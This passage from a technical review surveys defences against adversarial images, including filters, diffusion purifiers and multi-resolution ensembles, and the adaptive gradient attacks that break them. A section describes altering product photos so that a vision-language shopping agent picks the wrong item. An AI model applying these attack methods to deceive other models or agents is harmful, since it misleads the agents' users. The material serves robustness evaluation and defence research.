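JPEG compression and rounding do little to stop the attacks. The median filter does more, but Jia and colleagues' attack still succeeds 60.5% of the time against it, nearly as often as MPCAttack does with no filter. Success rates without a defence also depend heavily on the choice of images. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs per model, their attack averaged 75.0%, so the 100 pairs in the filter test were easier to attack than usual.

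In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) ran a similar check on ImageBind, a public encoder that other programs use to caption or generate images. The attacker had the encoder's weights and a large budget of 32/255. Across five settings of their attack, the share of captions that matched the attacker's target peaked at 56% without JPEG compression and 35% with it. For a simpler attack, the peak fell from 48% to 31%. They state that they did not adapt either attack to the compression.

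These results are lower bounds on the success of an attacker who knows about the defence, because that attacker can always use the unadapted attack. A median filter would therefore still let through at least 60.5% of attacks like Jia and colleagues' on similar images. An attacker with ImageBind's weights might do better by compressing the image at every step and treating JPEG as the identity in the backward pass, which is how Athalye and colleagues beat JPEG in 2018. The fall from 56% to 35% therefore measures how fragile the unadapted examples are, not how well compression would protect the encoder from an attacker who expects it.

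Adapting to a filter is less certain to work on a commercial model, because the attacker has to do it on public encoders and the result may not carry over. Another experiment by Jia and colleagues suggests that it might carry over. Their attack averages gradients over copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance, much as EOT does, and without this step its success rate falls from 85.5% to 67.5%. An attacker could add blurred, median-filtered and compressed copies to the same average, which might also change the ranking of the filters. The median filter is among the best in the table, but it gave almost no protection when He and colleagues built it into their attack in 2017.

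Sawai and Zhou also measured how much an image's features change under compression or blurring, which a detector could use as a signal. When they compressed unmodified images, the average similarity between the features before and after was 0.93 out of 1. For attacked images, the similarity was about 0.5 after compression and 0.3 or lower after blurring. Feature squeezing makes the same comparison, applied here to an encoder's features. But neither attack's objective rewarded keeping the features stable under these changes, and an adapted attack could add the similarity to its objective, as He and colleagues did with the feature-squeezing score.

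## Diffusion purifiers: when the attack's gradients were too weak

Every step of a diffusion purifier is differentiable, so an attacker should not need a differentiable stand-in like those used for rounding or JPEG compression. But the purifier takes so many steps that computing an exact gradient can take more memory than a graphics card has. For several years researchers attacked these defences with approximate gradients, which made the defences look much stronger than they were.

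### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, random noise gradually covers each picture, and a network learns to undo the damage one small step at a time. If it starts from pure noise, it generates a new picture. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts instead from a picture that might be an adversarial example and first adds a moderate amount of noise:

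$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

Lee and Kim (2023) use a noise schedule in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.90 after 100 steps. The picture keeps 95% of its contrast, and each pixel receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale brightness from −1 to 1, so this standard deviation is about 41 of the 255 levels, or five times what an attacker with a budget of 8/255 may add. Less noise might leave the attacker's change in place, while more would start to destroy the picture's content.

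There is also a theoretical argument for the defence, which Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) set out in *DiffBreak* before disputing it. If the model has learned the distribution $p$ of natural images perfectly, the probability that purifying $x$ produces an image $z$ is proportional to

$$p(z)\cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|z-x\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

The first factor favours natural images and the second favours images close to the input. An adversarial pattern that never occurs in nature has a tiny $p(z)$, so the purifier should almost never return it. Kassis and colleagues object that the real purifier only approximates $p$ with a network, and an attacker can exploit that network's errors as well as the classifier's.

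### What an exact gradient costs

To compute a gradient, software normally keeps the intermediate results of every layer until it has worked back to the input. The results from one run of a diffusion network fit in memory easily, but DiffPure runs the network 100 times on a CIFAR-10 image. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) measured memory use on another purifier, which takes 1,500 steps. Memory use grew in proportion to the number of steps and exceeded their graphics card's capacity after 150.

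DiffPure's evaluation avoided the problem by using the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and gets the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. The method needs very little memory because it recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them. The gradient is exact in theory, but Lee and Kim point out that the numerical solver limits its accuracy in practice.

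Checkpointing keeps the intermediate images, along with the random noise from each step, and discards everything else. A CIFAR-10 image is only 3,072 numbers, so a hundred of them take up hardly any space. On the way back, the software loads one saved image $x_t$, repeats that single denoising step with the same noise, and applies the chain rule to the loss $L$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}$$

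It then discards that step from memory and moves on to the next. Memory use stays constant, the computation takes about twice as long, and the gradient is exact apart from rounding.

This works only if the repeated steps match the original ones. Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in every earlier implementation they checked. For example, a widely used solver library rounds time values internally, so some attacks probably repeated each step at a slightly different time from the original.

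They found a worse problem in the test of MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the denoising. The steering is a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which common software leaves out by default. The MimicDiffusion paper had reported a robust accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10. With the missing part of the gradient restored, it was 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 purifications. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) describe the same mistake in the test of the purifier CLIPure. Its reported accuracy of 91.1% fell to zero once they corrected the gradient.

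### DiffPure's accuracy from 2022 to 2026

The DiffPure paper reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with PGD and EOT, computing gradients through what they call a surrogate process instead of with the adjoint method. The surrogate removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. It is used only to compute the attack's gradients, and the final test uses the original purifier. Switching from the adjoint method to the surrogate lowered robust accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%.

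In 2024, Wang and colleagues published DiffHammer, an attack that focuses on the random purifications that look most vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues then repeated several attacks with corrected gradients, and Du and colleagues ran their own exact-gradient attack in 2026. In the table, WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 are smaller and larger versions of the same kind of classifier, and APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

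| Test of DiffPure | Classifier | Attack and gradients | What counts as correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors, 2022 | WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack, adjoint | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | PGD with EOT, adjoint | One purification | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | PGD with EOT, surrogate | One purification | 46.84% |
| DiffHammer, 2024 | WRN-70-16 | DiffHammer, flawed checkpointing | All of ten | 22.66% |
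| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack, exact | All of ten | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack, exact | Majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Du and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | APGD with EOT, exact | One purification | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | APGD with EOT, exact | Average of 50 | 42.75% |

The lowest accuracies in the last column come from the strictest scoring, so the rows are not directly comparable. Among the tests that use one purification, nearly all of the fall in accuracy happened in 2023, when Lee and Kim stopped using the adjoint method. Exact gradients lower accuracy further, but by less. When Du and colleagues ran the surrogate attack on their own 510 images, accuracy averaged about 51% over 50 purifications, roughly eight points higher than under their exact attack. The surrogate attack took about 4 minutes per image, the exact attack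 took 18, and the adjoint attack, which was also the weakest, took 23.

Kassis's and Du's results are also close when both combine several purifications, at 39.45% and 42.75%, despite the different classifiers. DiffPure's accuracy at this budget is therefore probably around 40%. That is far above an undefended classifier, which gets almost nothing right, but well below the 66.01% that Lee and Kim measured for an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 under PGD. They also found that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy, in one case from 69.03% to 58.24%.

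BPDA would have missed most of this weakness. It left DiffPure's accuracy at 81.45% in Lee and Kim's test. The gap between attacks was even wider for the 1,500-step purifier, which repeatedly adjusts the image to lower an "energy" that a network assigns to it. In earlier tests with BPDA, its robust accuracy was 54.90%. Du and colleagues' exact attack reduced this to 6.08%, though on a version they had trained with smoother activation functions because the original gave poor gradients.

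### One purification, a vote or the worst of ten

DiffPure draws new noise each time, so it can classify the same image correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Suppose each purification of an adversarial example has some fixed chance of ending in the wrong label. The three ways of scoring then give very different answers:

| Chance of a wrong label per try | One try is correct | All ten tries are correct | Majority of many tries is correct |
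|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | Practically always |
| 40% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically always |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | Practically never |

A score based on one purification is right on average but noisy. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times. Accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one purification per image, and 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3% with 50.

DiffHammer raises a different objection, which is that an attacker whose image fails can often submit it again, for instance at a login screen that allows ten attempts before it locks. It therefore counts an attack as successful if any of ten purifications fails. Kassis and colleagues add that a spammer can retry without limit, so a system that purifies once and trusts the answer is safe only if failures are extremely rare. They recommend purifying several copies of the input and taking a majority vote, and the 39.45% figure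 was measured this way.

Du and colleagues warn that evaluations can also underestimate robustness. An attack that stops at the first wrong label, as AutoAttack usually does, may count a chance misclassification as a success. When they classified examples from an earlier attack, DiffAttack, using the average over 50 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%. The DiffAttack paper had reported 46.88%, though on different images.

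The warning also applies to the 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues ran ten purifications at each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first misclassification, so the attack had up to a thousand tries. An image with a 1% chance of being misclassified after each purification passes ten purifications about 90% of the time, but passes a thousand only 0.004% of the time. If the attacker then submitted that image, the system would still classify it correctly 99 times out of 100.

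Resubmission is still a real risk. In another test, Kassis and colleagues purified only the finished adversarial example, 20 times, and counted the attack as successful if any purified copy was misclassified. Accuracy was 30.86%, on the smaller classifier and after only 20 attack steps. Unmodified images are much more stable, with 89.06% classified correctly after each of ten purifications. The 20-try test, with the number of tries changed to match what the system allows, seems the fairest for a system that purifies once and allows retries. A system that votes should be tested on the result of the vote.

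### Randomness and low-frequency perturbations

DiffPure keeps 40% accuracy under attack, whereas earlier input transformations often fell to zero. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is mainly because DiffPure's randomness hides the classifier's weak points from the attacker, and less because it returns the image to the set of natural images.

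Lee and Kim's results support this only in part. They compared a sampler that adds fresh noise at every denoising step with one that adds noise only at the start, and attacked each with its own gradients. With 100 steps of initial noise, accuracy under attack was 44.77% for the sampler that adds fresh noise and 37.15% for the other. With 200 steps, the two were about equal, at 50.43% and 51.29%.

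Kassis and colleagues agree that randomness protects DiffPure against ordinary attacks, but they deny that DiffPure returns images to the natural distribution when an attacker targets the purifier itself. They prove that following exact gradients through the purifier shifts the distribution of its outputs towards images that the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem doesn't give the size of the shift, so we can't use it to predict how many images will fail within a given budget.

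If random noise is the obstacle, an attacker should look for changes that noise does not hide. Ordinary attacks alter neighbouring pixels almost independently, and a change of 8 levels in one pixel disappears under noise of 41 levels. But if the attacker brightens an 8 by 8 block of pixels by 8 levels, averaging over the block reduces the noise to about 5 levels, which is less than the change itself. The diffusion model may then treat the change as part of the picture.

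Kassis and colleagues built their low-frequency attack on this principle, adapting a method for removing watermarks. The attack passes the altered image through a chain of smoothing filters, which replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Every pixel has its own weights, and the attack learns them together with a direct change to the image. Instead of a budget per pixel, it uses LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares how a pretrained vision network responds to two images. In outline, it minimises

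$$\ell(x') + c\cdot\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x') - 0.05,\ 0\big)$$

where $\ell$ is high while the purified image still gets the correct label. The second term is zero as long as the perceptual distance stays below 0.05, and the attack discards any result above that limit.

Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.73% with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger one, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. On ImageNet, it fell to 0% with all three classifiers. Combining DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier did no better, with 0.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

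These results show that DiffPure's robustness depends heavily on the kind of change the test allows. They do not replace the 40%, because the attack has no $L_\infty$ limit and may change some pixels by more than 8/255. The limit of 0.05 comes from earlier work on watermarks and image matching, so it is fair here only if it also suits these images.

### TARO under the same attack

Wesego and Rooshenas report that their purifier, TARO, withstands low-frequency perturbations. Where DiffPure follows one path from noise to image, TARO adjusts the image over several rounds. In each round, a diffusion model denoises the image at two or more noise levels. The version with a low level gives a detailed estimate $u_f$ that may still contain traces of the attack, and the version with a high level gives a smoother estimate $u_c$. TARO moves the image towards

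$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

With $\gamma = 1.5$, a pixel at 0.40 in the smooth estimate and 0.50 in the detailed one gets a target of 0.55. The target starts from the smooth estimate and adds the exaggerated difference to restore detail.

A second version, TARO-AA, adds a network trained on adversarial examples to model what attackers' changes look like. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with the smaller classifier and two noise levels:

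| Attack | TARO | TARO-AA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.41% | 92.61% |
| PGD, $L_\infty$ 8/255, gradient approximated in one step | 88.27% | 86.91% |
| PGD, $L_2$ 0.5, gradient approximated in one step | 69.21% | 88.19% |
| AutoAttack, $L_\infty$, gradient through all steps | 71.09% | 87.50% |
| Low-frequency attack | – | 90.10% |

The main $L_\infty$ test overstated plain TARO's robustness by at least 17 points, since AutoAttack with the complete gradient reduced accuracy by that much more at the same budget. The $L_2$ result was already a sign of a problem. A change of 0.5 in $L_2$, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, is only about two levels per colour value, and DiffPure does much better at that limit than at $L_\infty$ 8/255, whereas TARO does worse. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that TARO corrects smooth, widely spread changes less well, but a weak $L_\infty$ attack would produce the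 same pattern.

TARO-AA is harder to dismiss, because using the complete gradient barely affected it. Its 90.10% accuracy under attack is still surprising, since the same attack brought a version of DiffPure to zero but lowered TARO-AA's ordinary accuracy by only about two points. Either the purifier removes almost every smooth change, or the attack gets little useful information through it. Repeating the attack with a much looser perceptual limit, like the large-budget check that Carlini and colleagues recommend, would help show which explanation is right. The tests are also small, with 64 images for the low-frequency attack and 128 for AutoAttack, so an attack designed by another group could change the results considerably.

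### Compression models that invent realistic detail

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied purifiers built from learned compression models, which need far less computation. These models encode an image in fewer bits and then reconstruct it. Some reproduce the original pixels as closely as possible, which tends to blur the result. Others are also trained for realism and fill in plausible detail. If compression discards the texture of a tree's leaves, a realistic model generates new texture, and the attacker's pattern may disappear with the old texture.

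One model, CRDR, has a realism setting, so Räber and colleagues could vary realism while keeping everything else the same. They attacked it on 5,000 ImageNet images using PGD with exact gradients. Without an attack, the classifier got 46.14% right with low realism and 62.02% with high realism.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
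| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

Realism helps at every setting, and better accuracy on unmodified images explains only part of the gain. At 4/255 and 400 steps, the realistic model keeps 31% of its original accuracy, compared with 17% for the other model. But Räber and colleagues used only ten steps for most of their comparisons, including the one where CRDR comes close to diffusion purifiers. At 8/255, a longer search removed nearly three quarters of the accuracy that remained after ten steps.

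They conclude that realism makes images inherently harder to attack and does not merely mask gradients. The evidence that it does more than mask gradients is fairly good. When they replaced the compression model's gradients with those of a network trained to imitate it, the attack on realistic CRDR was weaker at 4/255 and 8/255 than with the true gradients. Hyperprior, another model they tested, does mask its gradients. It kept about 79% accuracy at 8/255 under 400 steps of PGD, and replacing its gradients with random numbers gave the same result. With an imitation network's gradients, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

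Like DiffPure, realistic compression makes already robust classifiers less robust. When Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven adversarially trained classifiers, it lowered the robust accuracy of all of them. But CRDR is much faster, taking 1.5 seconds for 100 images compared with more than an hour for Lee and Kim's improved diffusion purifier. This speed also makes long attacks practical, so the weakness at 400 steps was much easier to find than it would be in a diffusion purifier.

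### Purifiers for agents that read web pages

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo et al., November 2026) tested diffusion purifiers on a newer kind of target, an agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent looks at a web shop with five products and chooses the one it was asked to find. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product to make the agent choose that instead. The budget of 64/255 makes the changes easy to see, but two annotators still recognised the altered products at least as well as the originals.

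Diffusion models often work at 256 by 256 pixels, and shrinking a page to that size destroys small text. On a separate test of reading text in photographs, shrinking the input lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points even without an attack. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points.

The main purifier, DC-4, is a shortened form of an earlier method called Divide-and-Conquer. It adds more noise to the regions that the model attends to, and runs the diffusion network four times instead of 200. DC-4+ also adds more noise to the rest of the page. Lin and colleagues first used static attacks, which they had hardened against compression and rescaling, and then an adaptive attack with exact gradients through every denoising step. These are the results on 60 pages:

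| Defence | Points lost on unmodified pages | Accuracy, static attacks | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, 16 levels | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, same noise level everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Diffusion purifiers resist attacks far better than simple filters while losing a similar amount of ordinary accuracy, and they keep most of that advantage when the attacker knows about them. Lin and colleagues describe the figures from the adaptive attack as upper bounds on robustness, and ran two checks on that attack.

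The first check, on 20 pages, raised the number of steps from 60 to 180 and added a restart. DC-4's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%, but that of the purifier with the same noise level everywhere fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, so the attack on it had not converged. The starting values are also about 40 points above the results for all 60 pages, so the check used either much easier pages or only part of the attack. For each page, the main test kept the best of several perturbations, including a low-frequency one, so a stable result in the check is weak evidence that the 57.5% is final.

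The second check raised the budget on ten pages:

| Budget | DC-4 | Same noise level everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 16/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 24/255 | 75% | 75% |
| 128/255 | 30% | 35% |

At the largest budget, where the attacker may change each pixel by half of the full range, accuracy falls, as it should, but the agent still chooses correctly on about a third of the pages. Accuracy need not fall to zero, because the attacker doesn't alter the photo of the right product and the agent can still pick it. But a better search might well do more damage at this budget. The check leaves out 64/255, the budget of the main test, and neither check covers DC-4+, whose 80.8% is the best adaptive result in the study.

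## Ensemble everything everywhere: one test too weak, another too strong

Most of the faulty tests described so far made a defence look stronger than it was, but a test can also make one look weaker if the attack changes images by more than its budget allows. Both errors occurred in tests of one defence within a few months. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed the defence in August 2024 and reported robust accuracy close to the best on record. In November, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) cut that accuracy to almost nothing, but a bug had let the attack exceed its budget. The corrected attack still defeats the defence on most images.

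### Several resolutions and several layers

The defence is inspired by the human eye, which makes constant small movements and so never has a single fixed view. The system shrinks a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR photograph to make copies 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, then enlarges these to full size and stacks them with the original. It also adds random noise to each of the four versions and slightly shifts its position, contrast and colour. A network then classifies the stack as one image with twelve colour channels instead of three. Each pixel in the coarsest copy summarises a block of 8 by 8 original pixels, so a fine adversarial pattern mostly averages out.

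Fort and Lakshminarayanan also combined predictions from the network's inner layers. Normally only the last layer produces a label, but they trained a small linear classifier on the output of each layer. When they altered images to fool the last layer, the classifiers on most earlier layers still predicted the original class. Attacks on early layers likewise left the middle and late layers mostly unaffected. But each attack targeted a single layer, so the experiment didn't show how well the layers would resist an attack on all of them. In 2017, Warren He and colleagues had found that an attacker could easily fool several detectors at once, even though examples made against one often failed against another.

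If the system averaged the layers' scores, an attacker could win by driving one layer's score for the wrong class extremely high. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a voting rule, CrossMax, to prevent this. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores (step 1). Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest value that any layer now gives that class (step 2). Finally, it takes the third-highest value for each class, and the class with the largest result wins. Here is the rule applied to invented scores from five layers, with the classes in the order cat, dog, ship:

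| Layer | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, −4 | 0, −2, −9 | 0, −2, −5 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 0 | 0, −1, −4 | 0, −1, 0 |
| 3 | 6, 3, −1 | 0, −3, −7 | 0, −3, −3 |
| 4 | 5, 1, −1 | 0, −4, −6 | 0, −4, −2 |
| 5 | 2, 30, 0 | −28, 0, −30 | −28, 0, −26 |
| Combined | Average: 4.4, 8, −1.2 | | Third-highest: 0, −2, −3 |

Four layers score "cat" highest, but an attacker has made layer 5 give "dog" a very high score. Averaging the scores gives "dog", while CrossMax gives "cat". Raising layer 5's dog score from 30 to 300 would not change the CrossMax result.

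The rule also makes the gradient much less useful. The final dog score of −2 comes from layer 1 alone, so its gradient doesn't show how to raise the other layers' dog scores. If the attacker raises layer 1's dog score by more than 1, layer 2 drops to third place and the gradient comes from layer 2 instead. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this switching between layers as an advantage.

"Ensemble everything everywhere" considers gradient masking. In one comparison at a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 22% with the two subtractions in the rule's order, 0% in the reverse order and 4% with neither. After a similar comparison on its main model, the paper concludes that the rule was very likely not masking gradients by accident. But masking explains this sensitivity to the order of the subtractions at least as well as real robustness does.

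### AutoAttack

Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured robustness with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) designed it to work without tuning in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of the attacks are versions of APGD. Ordinary PGD takes steps of a fixed size, and a poorly chosen size can make the attack fail. APGD starts with steps twice as large as the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

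One version of APGD raises the ordinary training loss. The other raises the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which in its untargeted form is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

where $Z_y$ is the correct class's logit and $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 6, 5 and 3 and the first class is correct, the loss is −1/3. If the network multiplies all its logits by 100, the loss is still −1/3. Defensive distillation, which defeated FGSM by making the logits very large, would therefore not weaken this loss.

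The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, does not use gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

This variety matters because a defence can stop one kind of attack completely and fail against another. One defence in Croce and Hein's tests had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the ordinary loss but 0% with the DLR loss. Another, k-winners-take-all, switches off all but the most active neurons in each layer, which makes the gradient chaotic. FAB failed against it on every image, but Square Attack cut its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

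Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models without randomness. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Croce and Hein nonetheless presented AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the ultimate attack.

In practice, AutoAttack has become more than that. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still used AutoAttack as the main test of a new randomised defence.

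The version for randomised defences averages 20 gradients at each step (EOT) and leaves out FAB, whose minimal changes seldom survive noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used it for their final results at 8/255:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Several resolutions, with CrossMax over the layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such models combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
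| Three such models, with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| Best earlier model on RobustBench | 73.7% | 42.7% |

The third row would have been remarkable if correct, because almost all earlier defences with comparable results depended on adversarial training, which is slow and usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images. But the CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 images, so the 71.9% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

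In the detailed results, the single model with CrossMax had 43.75% accuracy by the end of AutoAttack's run, but the reported figure is 53.1%. The higher figure appears to come from classifying the finished images again with fresh noise. If so, many of the attack's successes were chance errors.

### Gradients that look like pictures

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had a second argument for their defence. The changes that fool an ordinary network usually look like noise. When they attacked their own model, the changes looked like features of the target class, and an attack that started from scratch could produce a recognisable picture. They proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that make sense to people.

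According to Zhang and colleagues, this seemed convincing because an attack that can turn a blank image into something with cat-like features must be following a useful gradient, which seems to rule out gradient masking. Attacks on earlier robust models, such as adversarially trained ones, had also produced meaningful changes.

But the second point doesn't work in reverse. Robust models often have meaningful gradients, but a model can have them without being robust. The first point overlooks the size of the change, since an attack on a blank image may change every pixel without limit, while the attack on a photograph could change each pixel by at most 8/255. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, the surface was covered in sharp spikes. Fixing the random noise made it much smoother, and averaging over many draws of the noise revealed a stable overall slope with small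 spikes left on it. An attack without a limit can probably follow the overall slope past the spikes, whereas one confined to 8/255 has to search among them.

### What the re-test changed

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its public code. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 61.8% under AutoAttack, in line with the results published alongside the code. They then attacked 100 images at 8/255, improving the attack in stages. These are the corrected results:

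| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Images made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
| The same, then refined on the full defence | 11.3% |

Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, probably because it took 500 steps instead of 100. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that a long attack averages out a defence's randomness even without EOT.

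Zhang and colleagues caused the largest fall in accuracy, 21 points, by making adversarial examples on a copy of the model that replaced CrossMax with a simple average of the layers' scores, then trying them on the real defence. Most of these examples should have failed there if CrossMax had given the network real protection, so much of the apparent robustness came from CrossMax making existing adversarial examples harder to find.

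EOT lowered accuracy by another five points by making each gradient less noisy. The attack's remaining failures were mostly images that fooled the copy but not quite the real defence. For these, Zhang and colleagues restored CrossMax and ran more PGD steps from where the attack had stopped, trying repeatedly because the noise could make any single attempt fail. CrossMax still distorts the gradient, but the search starts so close to an adversarial example that even a poor gradient is enough.

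The defence's accuracy of 11.3% is about what random guessing among ten classes would achieve. In Croce and Hein's tests, the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. Croce and Hein, who invented AutoAttack, also found that its result for Ensemble everything everywhere was too high. They and Christian Schlarmann independently described a similar attack in a public comment in 2024.

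### Planting an adversarial example

Zhang and colleagues also checked the original evaluation with a test that doesn't require breaking the defence. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) had proposed it in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* as a kind of unit test, a small check with a known correct answer. The tester changes the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then sees whether the attack finds it.

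For each image, the tester makes one set of copies with small random changes and another set with changes that use the whole budget, such as 8/255. The tester then replaces only the network's last layer, training the new one to answer "A" for the first set and "B" for the second. If the new layer separates the two sets perfectly, the image itself gets "A" and every copy in the second set is an adversarial example within the budget. The tester then runs the original attack on this modified network, along with a random search of similar length. If the random search also succeeds, the test was too easy to be informative.

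The attack from the original evaluation passed on only 60% of images. On the other 40%, it missed an adversarial example that was certain to exist, so its failure to find one on the real defence was only weak evidence that the defence was robust.

Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to finding a faulty step in a proof, which removes the reason to believe the theorem without showing that it is false. They applied the test to thirteen published defences, and eleven of the original evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

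Detectors need a second version of the test. In the first, the detector accepts the planted example. It may also accept almost everything else on the modified task, so an attack that ignores the detector can still pass. The second version reverses the detector's decision, so the attack must find an example that the detector would normally reject. An attack that passes only one version is probably not taking the detector into account. This check could have shown that many static tests of detectors were too weak, without anyone designing an adaptive attack.

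### The bug in the re-test

The first version of the re-test reported much lower accuracies, 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with new code that tracked the size of the changes, but the results didn't match. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traces the mismatch to errors in the attackers' code.

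The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round could change a pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, but this limit was measured from the previous round's altered image instead of the original. A pixel at 100 could therefore reach 108 in the first round and 116 in the second, and the total change could reach 160 levels after 20 rounds. Fort measured maximum changes of 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 levels after the first four rounds, respectively. In one of Fort's examples, the attack had changed pixels by 83 levels, more than ten times the limit.

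Jie Zhang, the first author, confirmed the error on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The group then corrected its claims.

With the bug fixed, the defence still failed, though less completely. Its final CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 3.5% to 11.3%, while the earlier stages, which had already reduced accuracy to 27.5%, did not change.

The original 3.5% would not have looked wrong to a reader, because an undefended network also has near-zero accuracy at this budget. A check inside the attack's clipping step would have missed the error too, since the clipping was correct and only its reference image was wrong. Zhang and colleagues now recommend using one script to run the attack and save the attacked images, and a separate script to load and evaluate them. The second script can compare each saved image with the original from the dataset,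 so it doesn't rely on the attack's reference image. If the defence is random, the second script also classifies the images with fresh noise, which exposes attacks that succeeded by chance.

Fort's note also defends the original idea, arguing that the public code was a quick demonstration and that a stronger version, which uses all 54 layers of a larger network, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under adaptive attacks within 8/255. Zhang and colleagues could not test the original paper's larger models because those models had not been released. Fort calls the 20% figure preliminary. It is less than half the 46.3% that the original paper reported for a single model, and close to the 19.5% CIFAR-100 accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured on the public version before the final stage. Both results are far below the 42.7% of the best earlier model on the leaderboard.

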